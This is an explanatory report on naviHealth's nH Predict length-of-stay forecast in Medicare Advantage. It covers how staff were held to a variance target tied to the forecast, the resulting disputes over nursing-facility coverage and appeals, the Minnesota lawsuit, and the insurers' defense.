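# Predictions turned into targets in algorithmic utilization management

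## Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility stays and the nH Predict forecast

nH Predict is a computer program that forecasts how many days an older patient will spend in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that private Medicare plans hire for utilization management, meaning an insurer's review of whether care is necessary and covered, before or during treatment. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in that market, has owned naviHealth since 2020. A forecast of this sort has plain uses: a family that knows roughly when a parent is coming home can line up a carer or have a stair rail fitted. But Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth also judged its staff on how closely patients' stays kept to the forecast. Employees then had a reason to make the forecast come true.

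The argument over that practice depends on how Medicare pays private plans and on the steps a plan takes to stop paying for a stay.

### How Medicare pays the plans

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and older and for some younger people with disabilities. In Traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities directly for covered care. Members can instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the same benefits and the government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member. Private plans covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025 and received $494 billion in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

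The monthly payment depends on the insurer's bid, which is the amount it would need to cover an average member, including administrative costs and profit. Medicare compares the bid with a county benchmark set at between 95 and 115 percent of what Traditional Medicare expects to spend per person there, with a bonus for plans with high quality ratings. A plan that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus a "rebate" of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, which it must spend on extras for members, such as lower charges or services Medicare does not cover. Medicare also adjusts the payment for each member's age, diagnoses and other characteristics, so a plan gets more for someone with heart failure than for someone in good health.

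Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 a month, the plan bids $900, the member is of average risk and the rebate rate is 65 percent. The rebate is then $65, and the plan receives $965 whether the member spends no days in a nursing facility that month or thirty. If the plan pays the facility by the day, it keeps the money for each day it does not cover. In later years it may keep less of the saving, because a plan that expects lower costs can bid lower, and the gap between bid and benchmark then goes partly to extra benefits for members and partly back to the government. Federal rules also cap the profit an insurer may retain but, as an investment analyst told Ross and Herman, the cap does not apply to medical businesses that the same parent company may own.

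*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives Traditional Medicare's average costs in 2022 as about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation, and about $1,907 for thirty days of nursing and therapy visits at home. Private plans negotiate their own rates, people who go straight home are probably less ill, and a plan that ends a stay a week early saves only the cost of that week, so the gap of nearly $13,000 is not what a plan saves on a given patient. Still, plans clearly have a financial incentive to limit these stays. KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes the inspector general of the federal health department describing a "potential incentive for insurers to deny access to services".

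Nursing facilities have had the opposite incentive. Ross and Herman write that for decades many earned good margins by keeping patients as long as they could, and some billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never got. Neither the facility's preferred length of stay nor the plan's is a neutral measure of what the patient needs. Savings on care inside the plans also do not necessarily reach taxpayers. MedPAC estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that Medicare will spend 14 percent more on private-plan members, a projected $76 billion, than it would if they were in Traditional Medicare. It attributes the excess to the plans' healthier-than-expected membership and their fuller recording of diagnoses.

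### What Medicare covers in a nursing facility

A private plan must cover at least what Traditional Medicare covers, so the same test for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility applies to both. Families and estates of patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth over nH Predict in a Minnesota federal court in 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in that case, sets out the test. Medicare covers a stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day and if, "as a practical matter", the patient can get it only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility. Someone who needs therapy only twice a week does not qualify, nor does someone who needs it daily but could receive it effectively at home.

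Traditional Medicare also requires a prior hospital stay of at least three days, a condition that private plans may waive. It covers nursing-facility care for as long as the patient needs daily skilled care, up to 100 days, so a patient who stops needing that care on day 12 loses coverage that day. Families sometimes mistake this limit for a guarantee of 100 days. Medicare also covers skilled care meant to maintain a patient's present condition, so the patient does not have to be improving.

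Apart from the ceiling, the test contains no number of days. It depends on the patient's current condition, and a reviewer could apply it on any day of the stay without knowing how long anyone expected the stay to last. It does require a good deal of judgment, and two honest clinicians can read the same chart differently. For example, whether a patient could "practically" have therapy at home may depend on the stairs, who else lives there and whether that other person can manage an intravenous line.

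### Review before and during the stay

In Traditional Medicare, the facility generally treats the patient and then submits its costs, so any review of whether the care was necessary comes afterwards. Private plans review care earlier. Prior authorization is a review before the service begins, here before the patient moves from the hospital to the facility. A continued stay review during the stay decides whether coverage should continue, so a plan can approve a patient's admission and then end coverage two weeks later.

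naviHealth does both kinds of review for its clients. UnitedHealth Group puts its clinical staff at about 2,300 people, of whom roughly 2,000 are care coordinators: nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals who follow patients and deal with facilities and families. Some 460 of them work on prior authorization and 1,500 on continued stays. During a stay the care coordinator sets a date for review, collects the facility's records as the date approaches, and then either approves more days or refers the case upward. A care coordinator may approve coverage but may not deny it. Only a medical director, one of about 122 physicians at the company, can do that, after reviewing the patient's clinical information.

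Most public figures on denials concern prior authorization. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected the three largest insurers' denial rates for requests to enter a facility, and a federal appeals database that Ross and Herman consulted also mostly tracks disputes over such requests. Neither source provides a count of stays that a plan approved and then cut short, the cases in which the length-of-stay forecast matters most.

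### How coverage ends

When a plan decides to stop paying, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which lists the date covered services will end. CMS, the federal Medicare agency, regulates the form's wording. The patient may stay after that date but must pay unless an appeal succeeds. The notices can give little explanation. KFF Health News compared the notices given to two patients with different insurers and found identical passages in both. Each mentioned a review by the plan's medical director without giving the doctor's name or specialty, and each left out the conditions that made it hard for the patient to manage at home. Only patients who appeal receive a fuller document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage.

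The first appeal is fast and goes to a quality improvement organization, a contractor outside the insurer that Medicare pays to settle such disputes while the patient is still in the facility or has only just left. Former naviHealth staff told Ross and Herman that an appeal typically added several days to the stay. Even if the patient wins, the plan can review the case again and issue a new notice. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery in Connecticut, had two of naviHealth's payment denials overturned in July 2022. A few days after the second was overturned, naviHealth issued a third, which was upheld.

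A patient who loses the fast appeal can ask for a second review, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a ruling from the Medicare Appeals Council, and can then go to federal court. The later stages are slow, so by the time of the hearing the dispute is usually about who pays for care the patient has already received. Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old UnitedHealthcare member whose case KFF Health News followed, could walk only a few feet with help when her coverage stopped. She stayed another 18 days, at a cost of $10,406.36, and lost her first two appeals. The judge at the hearing also ruled for UnitedHealthcare, although the company sent no one to it.

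The appeal of a refused prior authorization starts differently. The insurer itself reconsiders the request, and if it refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer under contract to CMS. The appeal levels are the same from the judge upward.

### From SeniorMetrix to Home & Community Care

naviHealth began as SeniorMetrix, a small firm that analyzed data on the care people receive after leaving the hospital. Tom Scully, a private equity partner who had run the Medicare agency under President George W. Bush, bought the firm for $6 million and renamed it. "They had an algorithm," he recalled on a podcast quoted by Ross and Herman. naviHealth offered to manage plan members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and take a share of any savings. By the summer of 2015, it was managing this care for more than 2 million people.

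Scully sold naviHealth to Cardinal Health, a large healthcare conglomerate, for $410 million in 2015. The private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice paid $1.3 billion to take it over in 2018, and Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, bought it in May 2020 in a deal worth $2.5 billion. The company was then managing post-hospital care for 4.5 million Medicare Advantage members, as MedCity News reported in *naviHealth trades hands again with Optum acquisition* (2020).

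naviHealth had already been working for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, since about July 1, 2019, some ten months before the purchase. Anyone comparing UnitedHealthcare's record before and after naviHealth therefore has two dates to choose from, and the choice can matter. Other insurers use the company too. Humana has been a client since 2017, and Security Health Plan of Wisconsin and several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans have also hired it. Ross and Herman reckoned in late 2023 that its practices could affect more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

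UnitedHealth has since dropped the naviHealth name. A Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan notice to care providers, *NaviHealth to change its name to Home & Community Care* (2023), listed January 1, 2024 as the date and described the change as one of name only. In March 2025, BenefitsPRO (2025) called the business "Optum Home & Community (formerly NaviHealth)" when reporting UnitedHealthcare's decision to end prior authorization and reviews during treatment in more than 30 states for the home health services that the business manages. The decision did not apply to facility stays. The parties to the Minnesota lawsuit still call the company naviHealth.

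### What nH Predict takes in and gives out

Ross and Herman describe a care coordinator running the program for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator typed in the main diagnosis and the other conditions, then worked through menus on how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The program's known inputs are the patient's diagnoses, physical and mental abilities, age and living situation. It looks for similar people in a database of about 6 million past patients and bases its estimates on what happened to them. For this man, it estimated a stay of 17 days within minutes of the coordinator entering his details.

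nH Predict's full output is a six-page report. According to UnitedHealth Group, it includes the patient's expected gains in function, the intensity of therapy, the help the patient will need from a caregiver at discharge, the risk of a return to hospital, the estimated length of stay, and the places where similar patients went afterwards. The estimated stay can include a fraction of a day, as with one Wisconsin patient whose estimate was 16.6 days.

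The estimate is an average, so the decimal suggests more precision than the method can supply. If the program found just five comparable patients, who had stayed 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31 days, the average would be 17 days. None of the five stayed exactly that long, and two stayed longer, one by two weeks. With thousands of comparable patients, the average would be much steadier, but individual stays would still vary, and a new patient's stay could fall anywhere in that range. Past stays also ended for reasons other than recovery, such as family support and money.

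Staff used to run nH Predict in the hospital, to gauge what care the patient would need next, and again when the patient arrived at the nursing facility. A January 2022 naviHealth presentation, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, shows a care coordinator completing nH Predict at the hospital stage to find the "optimal" placement. According to UnitedHealth Group, care coordinators stopped using it for any part of prior authorization in May 2023, and naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which take patients with greater needs.

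nH Predict was still in use for continued stays in skilled nursing facilities as of February 2026. The company says care coordinators use the forecast to prepare for discharge, by ordering equipment or arranging care at home, and to help choose the dates on which they will review whether coverage should continue, though they set the final schedule using their own clinical judgment. It also says medical directors do not rely on the forecast when they deny coverage, which the plaintiffs dispute. Even by the company's account, the forecast has some influence over when a patient's coverage is reviewed.

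### What naviHealth has not disclosed

naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where the records of the 6 million past patients came from, what kinds of patients they were, or how they divide by age, race, sex and income. A senior clinical manager told Ross and Herman that the company had built the database over many years from providers' reports on the care patients received and how they fared. A spokesperson added that it includes other Medicare Advantage members, with details of their location and "social vulnerability", but declined to give more detail. The number of recorded stays that naviHealth managed itself is therefore unknown. If that number is large, the program is partly learning from the results of the company's own earlier decisions.

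The forecast's accuracy is also poorly documented. naviHealth has published no study of how the program performs in practice, could not point to a peer-reviewed study comparing its predicted discharge dates with what happened to patients, and does not share the results of any internal checks. Patients may not see the report. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare members for free, often found it only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth says its staff routinely share the findings with doctors and patients, though not necessarily the report itself.

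The lawsuit may fill some of these gaps. In an *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth in March to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. A further *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company more time to produce them. The court refused to give the plaintiffs the program's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that these are relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The case could therefore show how naviHealth used the forecast without letting outsiders check how the program calculates it.

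## How naviHealth made the forecast a staff performance target

Most of what is public about this practice comes from two articles that Ross and Herman published in July and November 2023. The full text is on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for their series. Their written evidence consists of one care coordinator's performance goals, a presentation for a larger group of employees, training documents and internal messages. The rest is testimony from former employees, five for the July article and three for the November one. All except Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The documents deserve more weight than the testimony because former employees who agree to talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical of the roughly 2,000 care coordinators.

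### From the forecast to the notice

The process starts when the patient reaches the nursing facility. naviHealth says its policy is to run nH Predict after the facility's staff have evaluated the patient, although one patient's wife recalled getting a discharge date by phone before any evaluation. The tool's estimated length of stay gives the care coordinator a projected discharge date.

In one training document, naviHealth instructed coordinators to discuss the forecast twice with both the patient and the clinicians overseeing the patient's care. They were to mention the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that a later payment denial would not leave the patient "surprised". They were to talk again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Staff had to log each conversation, and managers audited the logs.

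Early warning helps a family that has to find a carer or move a bed downstairs. But the timetable was also based on the assumption that a denial would come. A medical director makes that decision, so a coordinator who gives a day or two's warning must already know or expect it.

The continued stay review comes between the two conversations. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth directed coordinators to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the program projected. They quote no document for this, so it may rest on testimony alone. UnitedHealth Group maintains that coordinators set the final dates themselves. The timing matters even if every reviewer applies Medicare's test correctly, because coverage usually continues until somebody reviews it. Scheduling the review for the forecast date makes that a likely date for coverage to end.

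The coordinator then either supports more days or refers the case to a medical director. The company says coordinators can approve more days themselves, but Lynch and the other former coordinators in the November article said they had to ask for extensions and that medical directors refused most of their requests.

Internal messages from 2021 support part of the staff's account. Employees in at least two states complained that medical directors were ending coverage for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. One physician repeatedly overruled the staff, and a supervisor wrote that this reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor told the staff to keep documenting their cases as well as they could, and said some poor decisions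 were inevitable with so many complicated patients. A senior clinical manager told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

If the medical director ends coverage, the patient receives the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), from the Minnesota lawsuit, says care coordinators recommend issuing these notices. UnitedHealth answers that medical directors decide, which is consistent with the plaintiffs' claim.

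Coordinators did all this for many patients at once. Ross and Herman watched one coordinator work through a list of 27 patients, which had reached 40 during one recent week. When asked whether it was possible to process everyone correctly, the coordinator said no. Someone that short of time will probably use a date already on the screen.

### "Why would this patient be any different?"

Nursing facilities often objected to discharges, and naviHealth gave its staff responses to use. One training document, which naviHealth updated soon after Optum bought the company in May 2020, covered two common objections.

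If a facility resisted discharging a patient with a feeding tube, the coordinator was to cite Medicare's coverage test, under which the tube had to supply 26 percent of the patient's daily calories to count as a skilled service. If a nurse argued more generally that the patient would not be safe at home, the coordinator was to reply, in part, that the forecast came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients around the country. The question "Why would this patient be any different?" came next in the document.

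Many similar patients also stayed longer than the average. Adjusting for severity narrows the spread in lengths of stay but doesn't remove it, and the adjustment can only use what someone entered into the program. A nurse who has watched the patient try to get out of bed may know something that was never entered.

A naviHealth spokesperson said the company meant the document to get facilities to provide evidence for a longer stay, and did not mean it as absolute. That use of the question is plausible, since a facility that wants payment should be able to explain why. But it leaves the facility to show why the patient differs from the average, while Medicare's test is what care the patient needs that day.

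### The variance target

By 2022 naviHealth assessed its care coordinators partly on how closely patients' stays matched its forecasts. A document setting out one coordinator's goals for 2023 required the coordinator to "ensure appropriate utilization" by keeping variance from the forecast length of stay to "<1% overall". The coordinator's goal for 2022 had been less than 3 percent. A presentation for a larger group of employees also listed the 1 percent target.

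The calculation adds up all the coordinator's patients:

variance = (total actual days − total forecast days) ÷ total forecast days

In Ross and Herman's example, ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total. Described this way, the target limits only overruns. A coordinator whose patients stayed a total of 80 days would meet it despite being 20 percent off the forecast, while one whose patients stayed 102 days would miss it. Whether coordinators meet the target is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the forecasts were.

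The table uses an invented caseload of ten patients, each forecast to stay 10 days. It shows the average stay left for the other patients when one or two don't match their forecast. The calculations assume limits of exactly 3 and 1 percent and count all 10 forecast days toward the total even when a patient leaves early.

| What happens | Average left for the others, 3% limit (103 days) | Average left for the others, 1% limit (101 days) |
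|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10.3 days | 10.1 days |
| One patient stays 20 days | 9.2 days | 9.0 days |
| One patient returns to hospital on day 3 | 11.1 days | 10.9 days |
| One stays 20 days and another returns to hospital on day 3 | 10.0 days | 9.8 days |

If a coordinator has ten patients, each forecast to stay 10 days, the 1 percent limit allows 101 days in total. If one patient needs 20 days, the other nine must average 9 days each, a day less than their forecasts, even though nothing about them has changed. If a patient relapses and returns to hospital on day 3, the coordinator's figures improve, because the 7 unused days can go to other patients.

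The 2023 document specified that the 1 percent included "short stays", in which patients quickly return to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the two years are harder to compare than the drop from 3 to 1 suggests. If naviHealth left short stays out of the calculation in 2022 and counted them in full in 2023, the newer target could be looser. In the invented caseload with one return to hospital on day 3, the other nine patients could average 10.3 days under the 2022 rule and 10.9 under the 2023 rule. With short stays of that length, the 2023 target would be looser whenever they made up more than about 3 percent of the caseload. How naviHealth treated short stays in 2022 is not public, but the former staff experienced the change as a tightening.

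Chance also strongly affects whether a coordinator meets a target this narrow. Suppose every patient has a forecast of 17 days, the forecasts are right on average, and individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. A coordinator with 27 such patients would exceed the 1 percent limit a little under half the time through luck alone. With 500 patients over a year, the chance of exceeding it would still be about one in three. With 100,000 patients across a whole company, it would be close to zero. The limit could therefore show whether a large insurer's stays were getting longer overall, but for a single coordinator it would mostly measure luck, unless the coordinator could influence when patients left.

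### The company's reply

naviHealth's main defense is that the target was a company-wide one. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1 percent was based on data from the whole company and was one of several measures of performance. If coordinators missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons. They would not apply it to the care of an individual patient or use it in isolation to judge an employee. UnitedHealth denied that it encouraged staff to use a tool to deny care, and said it considers many factors when it assesses clinicians.

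Some of this fits the documents. The presentation also covered how many patients coordinators managed per day and what share they spoke to in person rather than by phone, so length of stay was not the only measure. STAT also calls the 1 percent an "overall target" when summarizing its reporting in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

But the figure appears in one employee's goals for the year, and the presentation compared the coordinators' monthly results with it. They met the target early in 2023 and rose above it in the summer. Most likely, naviHealth set the number for the company and then applied it to teams and individuals. At that level, it is subject to the chance variation described above.

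The claim about individual patients is true of the formula, which sets no limit on any one stay. But a coordinator's total is the sum of individual stays, so a supervisor who asks why the coordinator is over the limit will soon be asking about particular patients. Former staff described such conversations.

### What happened to staff who went over

The former employees traced the pressure to Optum's purchase of naviHealth. naviHealth then hired many more clinicians, and Optum set out to standardize their training and their answers to coverage questions. Patrick Conway, the executive in charge, had been Medicare's top clinician and favored lean management, a method from Toyota's factories that aims to remove low-value work. He said in a podcast that most people would rather be at home, and asked how to get those who do go to a nursing home out "as soon as possible".

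According to the former staff, managers resisted when a coordinator tried to extend a stay past the projected date, and might ask whether a coordinator who did so repeatedly needed retraining. When patients were not ready on time, supervisors asked what the coordinator could have done differently, and did not accept the answer that the patient was still very ill. One former coordinator said the forecast had once been a way to anticipate how long a stay would last, but became something "you'd better make happen or there's consequences".

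The evidence for when the forecast became a target is mostly testimony. The performance goals that Ross and Herman describe are for 2022 and 2023, so they show that the goal became stricter under Optum but not what it was before the purchase. Target values also appear in a naviHealth white paper as early as 2019. The former staff did not object to the software itself. Several found it helpful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs, and one supported its use because it was meant to get people home sooner, where they generally want to be and face less risk of infection.

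Lynch gave the most detailed account. She said supervisors told her to keep her variance below 3 percent, and later below 1 percent, which she called "insane" because it made no allowance for a patient who caught pneumonia or Covid. naviHealth put her on a performance plan, gave her chances to improve and fired her in spring 2023. She said the reasons included the length-of-stay target, other performance goals and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal is therefore evidence that the target counted against her, but it doesn't show that a coordinator would be fired for missing the target alone.

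She also described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet use the stairs in his home when his projected discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the facility whether it had trained him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The facility's director of rehabilitation said that would not be safe. Lynch acknowledged that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the case shows how hard managers pushed to meet the date, but not that the plan wrongly denied him care.

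The variance target applied to care coordinators, who cannot deny coverage. Ross and Herman report no such target for medical directors, and UnitedHealth Group has agreed to give the plaintiffs documents showing that directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Coordinators can still affect the length of a stay. Ordering a walker or a wheelchair ramp early shortens the stay and helps the patient. Scheduling a review sooner, sending a doubtful case to a medical director or deciding not to ask for an extension might also shorten it, with the same effect on the variance figure, but may not help the patient.

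### Appeals as a performance problem

An appeal usually lengthens a stay, which makes the target harder to meet. In the invented caseload of ten, one appeal that adds four days to a patient's stay adds four times the one-day margin, if those days count toward the target.

Internal communications show that supervisors worried about the growing number of appeals. At a 2023 meeting, a supervisor showed care coordinators how appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of the year, and how often Livanta and Kepro, the two outside contractors that decide the fast appeals, had sided with patients. Lynch said managers also tracked each coordinator's appeals, and that a supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed.

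naviHealth did ask coordinators to put that question to patients. One former coordinator refused, saying it was "almost like a threat". The company said it had no wish to intimidate anyone and wanted to learn about unresolved problems so that it could improve its service. A patient who hears the question from the company that has just stopped paying might reasonably take it either way.

Patients who won an appeal could be denied again. A former coordinator told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had directed her to request updated medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She said that "99.9% of the time" the company would then issue another denial. She probably didn't mean that figure literally, but there is other evidence of repeated denials, including the three that Gary Bent received.

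A naviHealth spokesperson gave two explanations for the repeated denials. Sometimes an obstacle to discharge is gone, for example because a family has installed a ramp. At other times the company disagrees with the contractor's finding that the patient qualifies for coverage. The first explanation is a good reason for a new review. The second is more troubling, because the company needs to win only one appeal to end coverage, however many the patient has already won. If a patient had an 80 percent chance of winning each appeal, and the results were independent, the chance of winning three in a row would be about 51 percent. Real appeals are not independent, since patients recover and a later denial may be right when an earlier one was wrong.

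### What is known about practice after 2023

In November 2023 naviHealth relaxed some of its rules on admission to facilities. Until then, staff who handled prior authorization had to send certain groups of patients, such as permanent nursing-home residents, straight to a medical director. On November 8 the company told these staff that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". naviHealth said an internal review had prompted the change. One employee said managers then asked staff to log each approval for a permanent resident in a spreadsheet, but the company's spokesperson was unaware of this instruction. None of this shows what happened to the variance target for patients already in a facility.

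The lawsuit may settle that. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth evaluated coordinators directly on their adherence to nH Predict and disciplined those who departed from it, and they asked for personnel records to prove it. In February 2026 UnitedHealth Group opposed the request, arguing that coordinators do not deny coverage, so their performance measures could not show that medical directors relied on the forecast. The company's point about the directors' reasoning is fair, but coordinators help decide which cases a director sees and when. In its argument, the company did not say whether it still had a target for length of stay.

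The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in March that the coordinators' records were "directly relevant". It ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to November 2017 on how care coordinators, and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, were evaluated, paid and disciplined. It refused to order the disciplinary files of all naviHealth employees. The records covered by the order start well before Optum bought naviHealth, so they could help show whether the pressure increased after the sale, as the former employees claim.

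The judge moved UnitedHealth's deadline for handing over the documents from March 30 to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*), and in May the District Court granted another short extension. By August the two sides were arguing over how to calculate damages, with expert reports and the motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action still to come, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). When Potter (2026) reviewed the case in late September in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, STAT's 2023 reporting was still the source for the 1 percent target.

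## The insurers' case: the forecast helps planning and physicians decide

UnitedHealth's defense is that coordinators use the forecast to prepare for a patient's discharge, while physicians apply Medicare's test to the patient's records to decide whether coverage should end. If naviHealth does keep these tasks separate, a badly wrong forecast might cause a wheelchair ramp to arrive a week early, but it can't end anyone's coverage.

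UnitedHealth Group makes this defense most fully in the memorandum it filed in the Minnesota lawsuit in February 2026. For its account of daily practice, the company relies mainly on sworn declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler. It cites Druga on how naviHealth is organized and how coordinators use nH Predict, and Vogler on how the medical directors work. Lying in a sworn declaration is a crime, so these accounts deserve more weight than a spokesperson's remarks. But as of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed that August, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not yet questioned Druga, Vogler or any other fact witness in a deposition.

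### Physicians make the denials

Only a medical director can deny coverage, and naviHealth has about 122 of them, alongside some 2,000 care coordinators. According to Vogler, new directors train for eight to twelve weeks. For each type of facility, a physician with that expertise writes and presents the training, and new directors practice applying Medicare's criteria under an expert's direction.

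This gives patients some protection, because a coordinator acting alone can misapply Medicare's test to approve days but not to refuse them. It also matches UnitedHealthcare's promise to members, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and physicians make coverage decisions. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in the Minnesota case, UnitedHealth said discovery would show that physicians, "not AI", made the disputed denials. naviHealth had told Ross and Herman much the same in March 2023, eight months before the patients sued.

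At least one of the plaintiffs' allegations seems to be wrong. They claimed that naviHealth refused prior authorization for a patient, Frank Perry, to enter a rehabilitation hospital, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth's records show that it approved the request. Druga adds that nH Predict's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities and that naviHealth doesn't use the software for rehabilitation hospitals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that last point because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it, but left open whether naviHealth uses the software to make coverage decisions in nursing facilities.

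UnitedHealth says medical directors have "never relied" on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators stopped using it for any part of that process in May 2023. For continued stays, the reviews mainly in dispute, it says in the present tense that directors decide without relying on the forecast. It also denies that the software ever supplanted physicians' decisions, but that is a weaker claim, because a physician can make a decision personally and still give the forecast some weight.

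Records that Ross and Herman obtained suggest that at least one medical director considered the forecast when judging coverage. In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone, was recovering from a shattered shoulder in a Wisconsin nursing home. Two days before her insurer, Security Health Plan, denied payment, a medical director at its contractor, naviHealth, cited her forecast of 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The plan stopped paying on day 17. The citation shows that the director had the forecast and thought it relevant to the coverage test. It doesn't prove that the forecast settled the matter, because the director also gave a clinical reason, that she had recovered enough. Her case also predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

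### What the forecast is for

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps coordinators deal with obstacles to a safe discharge while there is still time. Suppose a patient needs a ramp that takes ten days to install. If the coordinator orders it on the day the patient is well enough to leave, the patient spends ten more days in the facility. With a forecast of 17 days, the coordinator could order it on day 7. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate for this, because if the patient goes home on day 20 instead, the ramp is unused for three days without harming anyone.

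The same is true of Druga's other examples, arranging home care and finding the patient somewhere else to live. This is the most convincing part of the insurers' case, and even former staff who disliked the performance targets found the software useful for such planning. UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had given countless families information they would not otherwise have received. CMS also allows plans to use software to help predict the length of a stay, though it told the reporters that plans may not end coverage on the prediction alone.

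One case suggests that a discharge date set early could change. naviHealth phoned Gary Bent's wife, Gloria, to say that he would be discharged on July 4, 2022. The caller said that if she wanted to look after him herself, she should consider moving, because their home was not wheelchair accessible. She found the call jarring, although a family does need to know about such a problem early. naviHealth then dropped the July 4 date and issued its first payment denial on July 23. It's not certain that the July 4 date came from nH Predict, but the company evidently did not treat it as final.

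Druga also says that coordinators use the forecast to help schedule reviews. UnitedHealth compares these reviews with the periodic assessments that Medicare requires. Under the rule it cites, a facility must complete a first assessment with a reference date no later than day 8, and further assessments when it finds them necessary to account for changes in the patient's needs. Neither the deadline nor the need for further assessments depends on when similar patients went home.

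### The case for shorter stays

An older argument about waste underlies the legal defense. Tom Scully, naviHealth's founder, knew that private plans were losing money on care after hospital stays. On a podcast in 2020, he recalled that many of their members spent "20 days in a nursing home" because Medicare's rules allowed it. "It was just like Pavlov's bell," he said. He did not explain the number, but Traditional Medicare charges patients nothing for the first 20 days and a daily copayment from day 21. If many stays end just before the copayment starts, their length probably depends on the copayment as well as on the patients' recovery. A forecast based on similar patients would at least give the plan something to compare with a facility's request.

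Independent evidence supports the general point that use of this care varied widely. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated in *Variation in Health Care Spending* (2013) that regional differences in Medicare spending would shrink by 73 percent if spending on care after hospital did not vary. That figure also covers home health care and rehabilitation hospitals, and it compares regions, not individual nursing facilities. Still, differences that large are hard to explain by illness alone. Spencer Perlman, the investment analyst whom Ross and Herman interviewed, also said there was "undeniably waste" in Traditional Medicare, although he thought that following the software's output without question would go against Medicare policy.

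The variation can't show which patients stayed too long. If one facility keeps hip-fracture patients for 15 days and another keeps similar patients for 25, the longer stays may be wasteful, the shorter ones may be unsafe, or both. An insurer that wants to remove only the wasted days still has to examine each patient, as UnitedHealth says its physicians do.

Scully told Ross and Herman in 2023 that the concept behind naviHealth was "totally correct" because it removes wasteful spending, and that he did not believe the algorithms restricted necessary care. When the reporters described the volume of denials and overturned appeals, he said he had sold his stake eight years earlier and had "no idea what United's doing". His comments are therefore good evidence of naviHealth's purpose, but not of how UnitedHealth has run it. He added that if the company was overdoing it and wrongly denying care,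 it was foolish and was hurting its own reputation.

Patrick Conway, who took charge of naviHealth's parent unit in 2020, based the argument mainly on patients' interests. He favored lean management, in which a day in a facility after a patient could manage at home is waste, like a car part waiting on a shelf. He said most people would rather be at home, so the task was to find new kinds of patient-centered care that would keep them healthy there. On this view, the insurer replaces days in the facility with care at home rather than simply ceasing to pay for them. UnitedHealth has spent billions of dollars buying providers of in-home care, so it had some means of doing this. It also had a business interest in doing so. In 2021 its chief executive, Andrew Witty, recommended the businesses Conway was building to investors and called such projects "the next wave of Optum growth".

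The argument isn't wrong just because insurers profit from it, and patients' preference for home is surely real. But that preference usually assumes they can cope there. Someone who can't yet get to the toilet alone may badly want to go home and still be better off staying another week. The argument is therefore strongest for patients who are ready to leave and have home care in place, and much weaker as a reason to aim for a particular discharge date.

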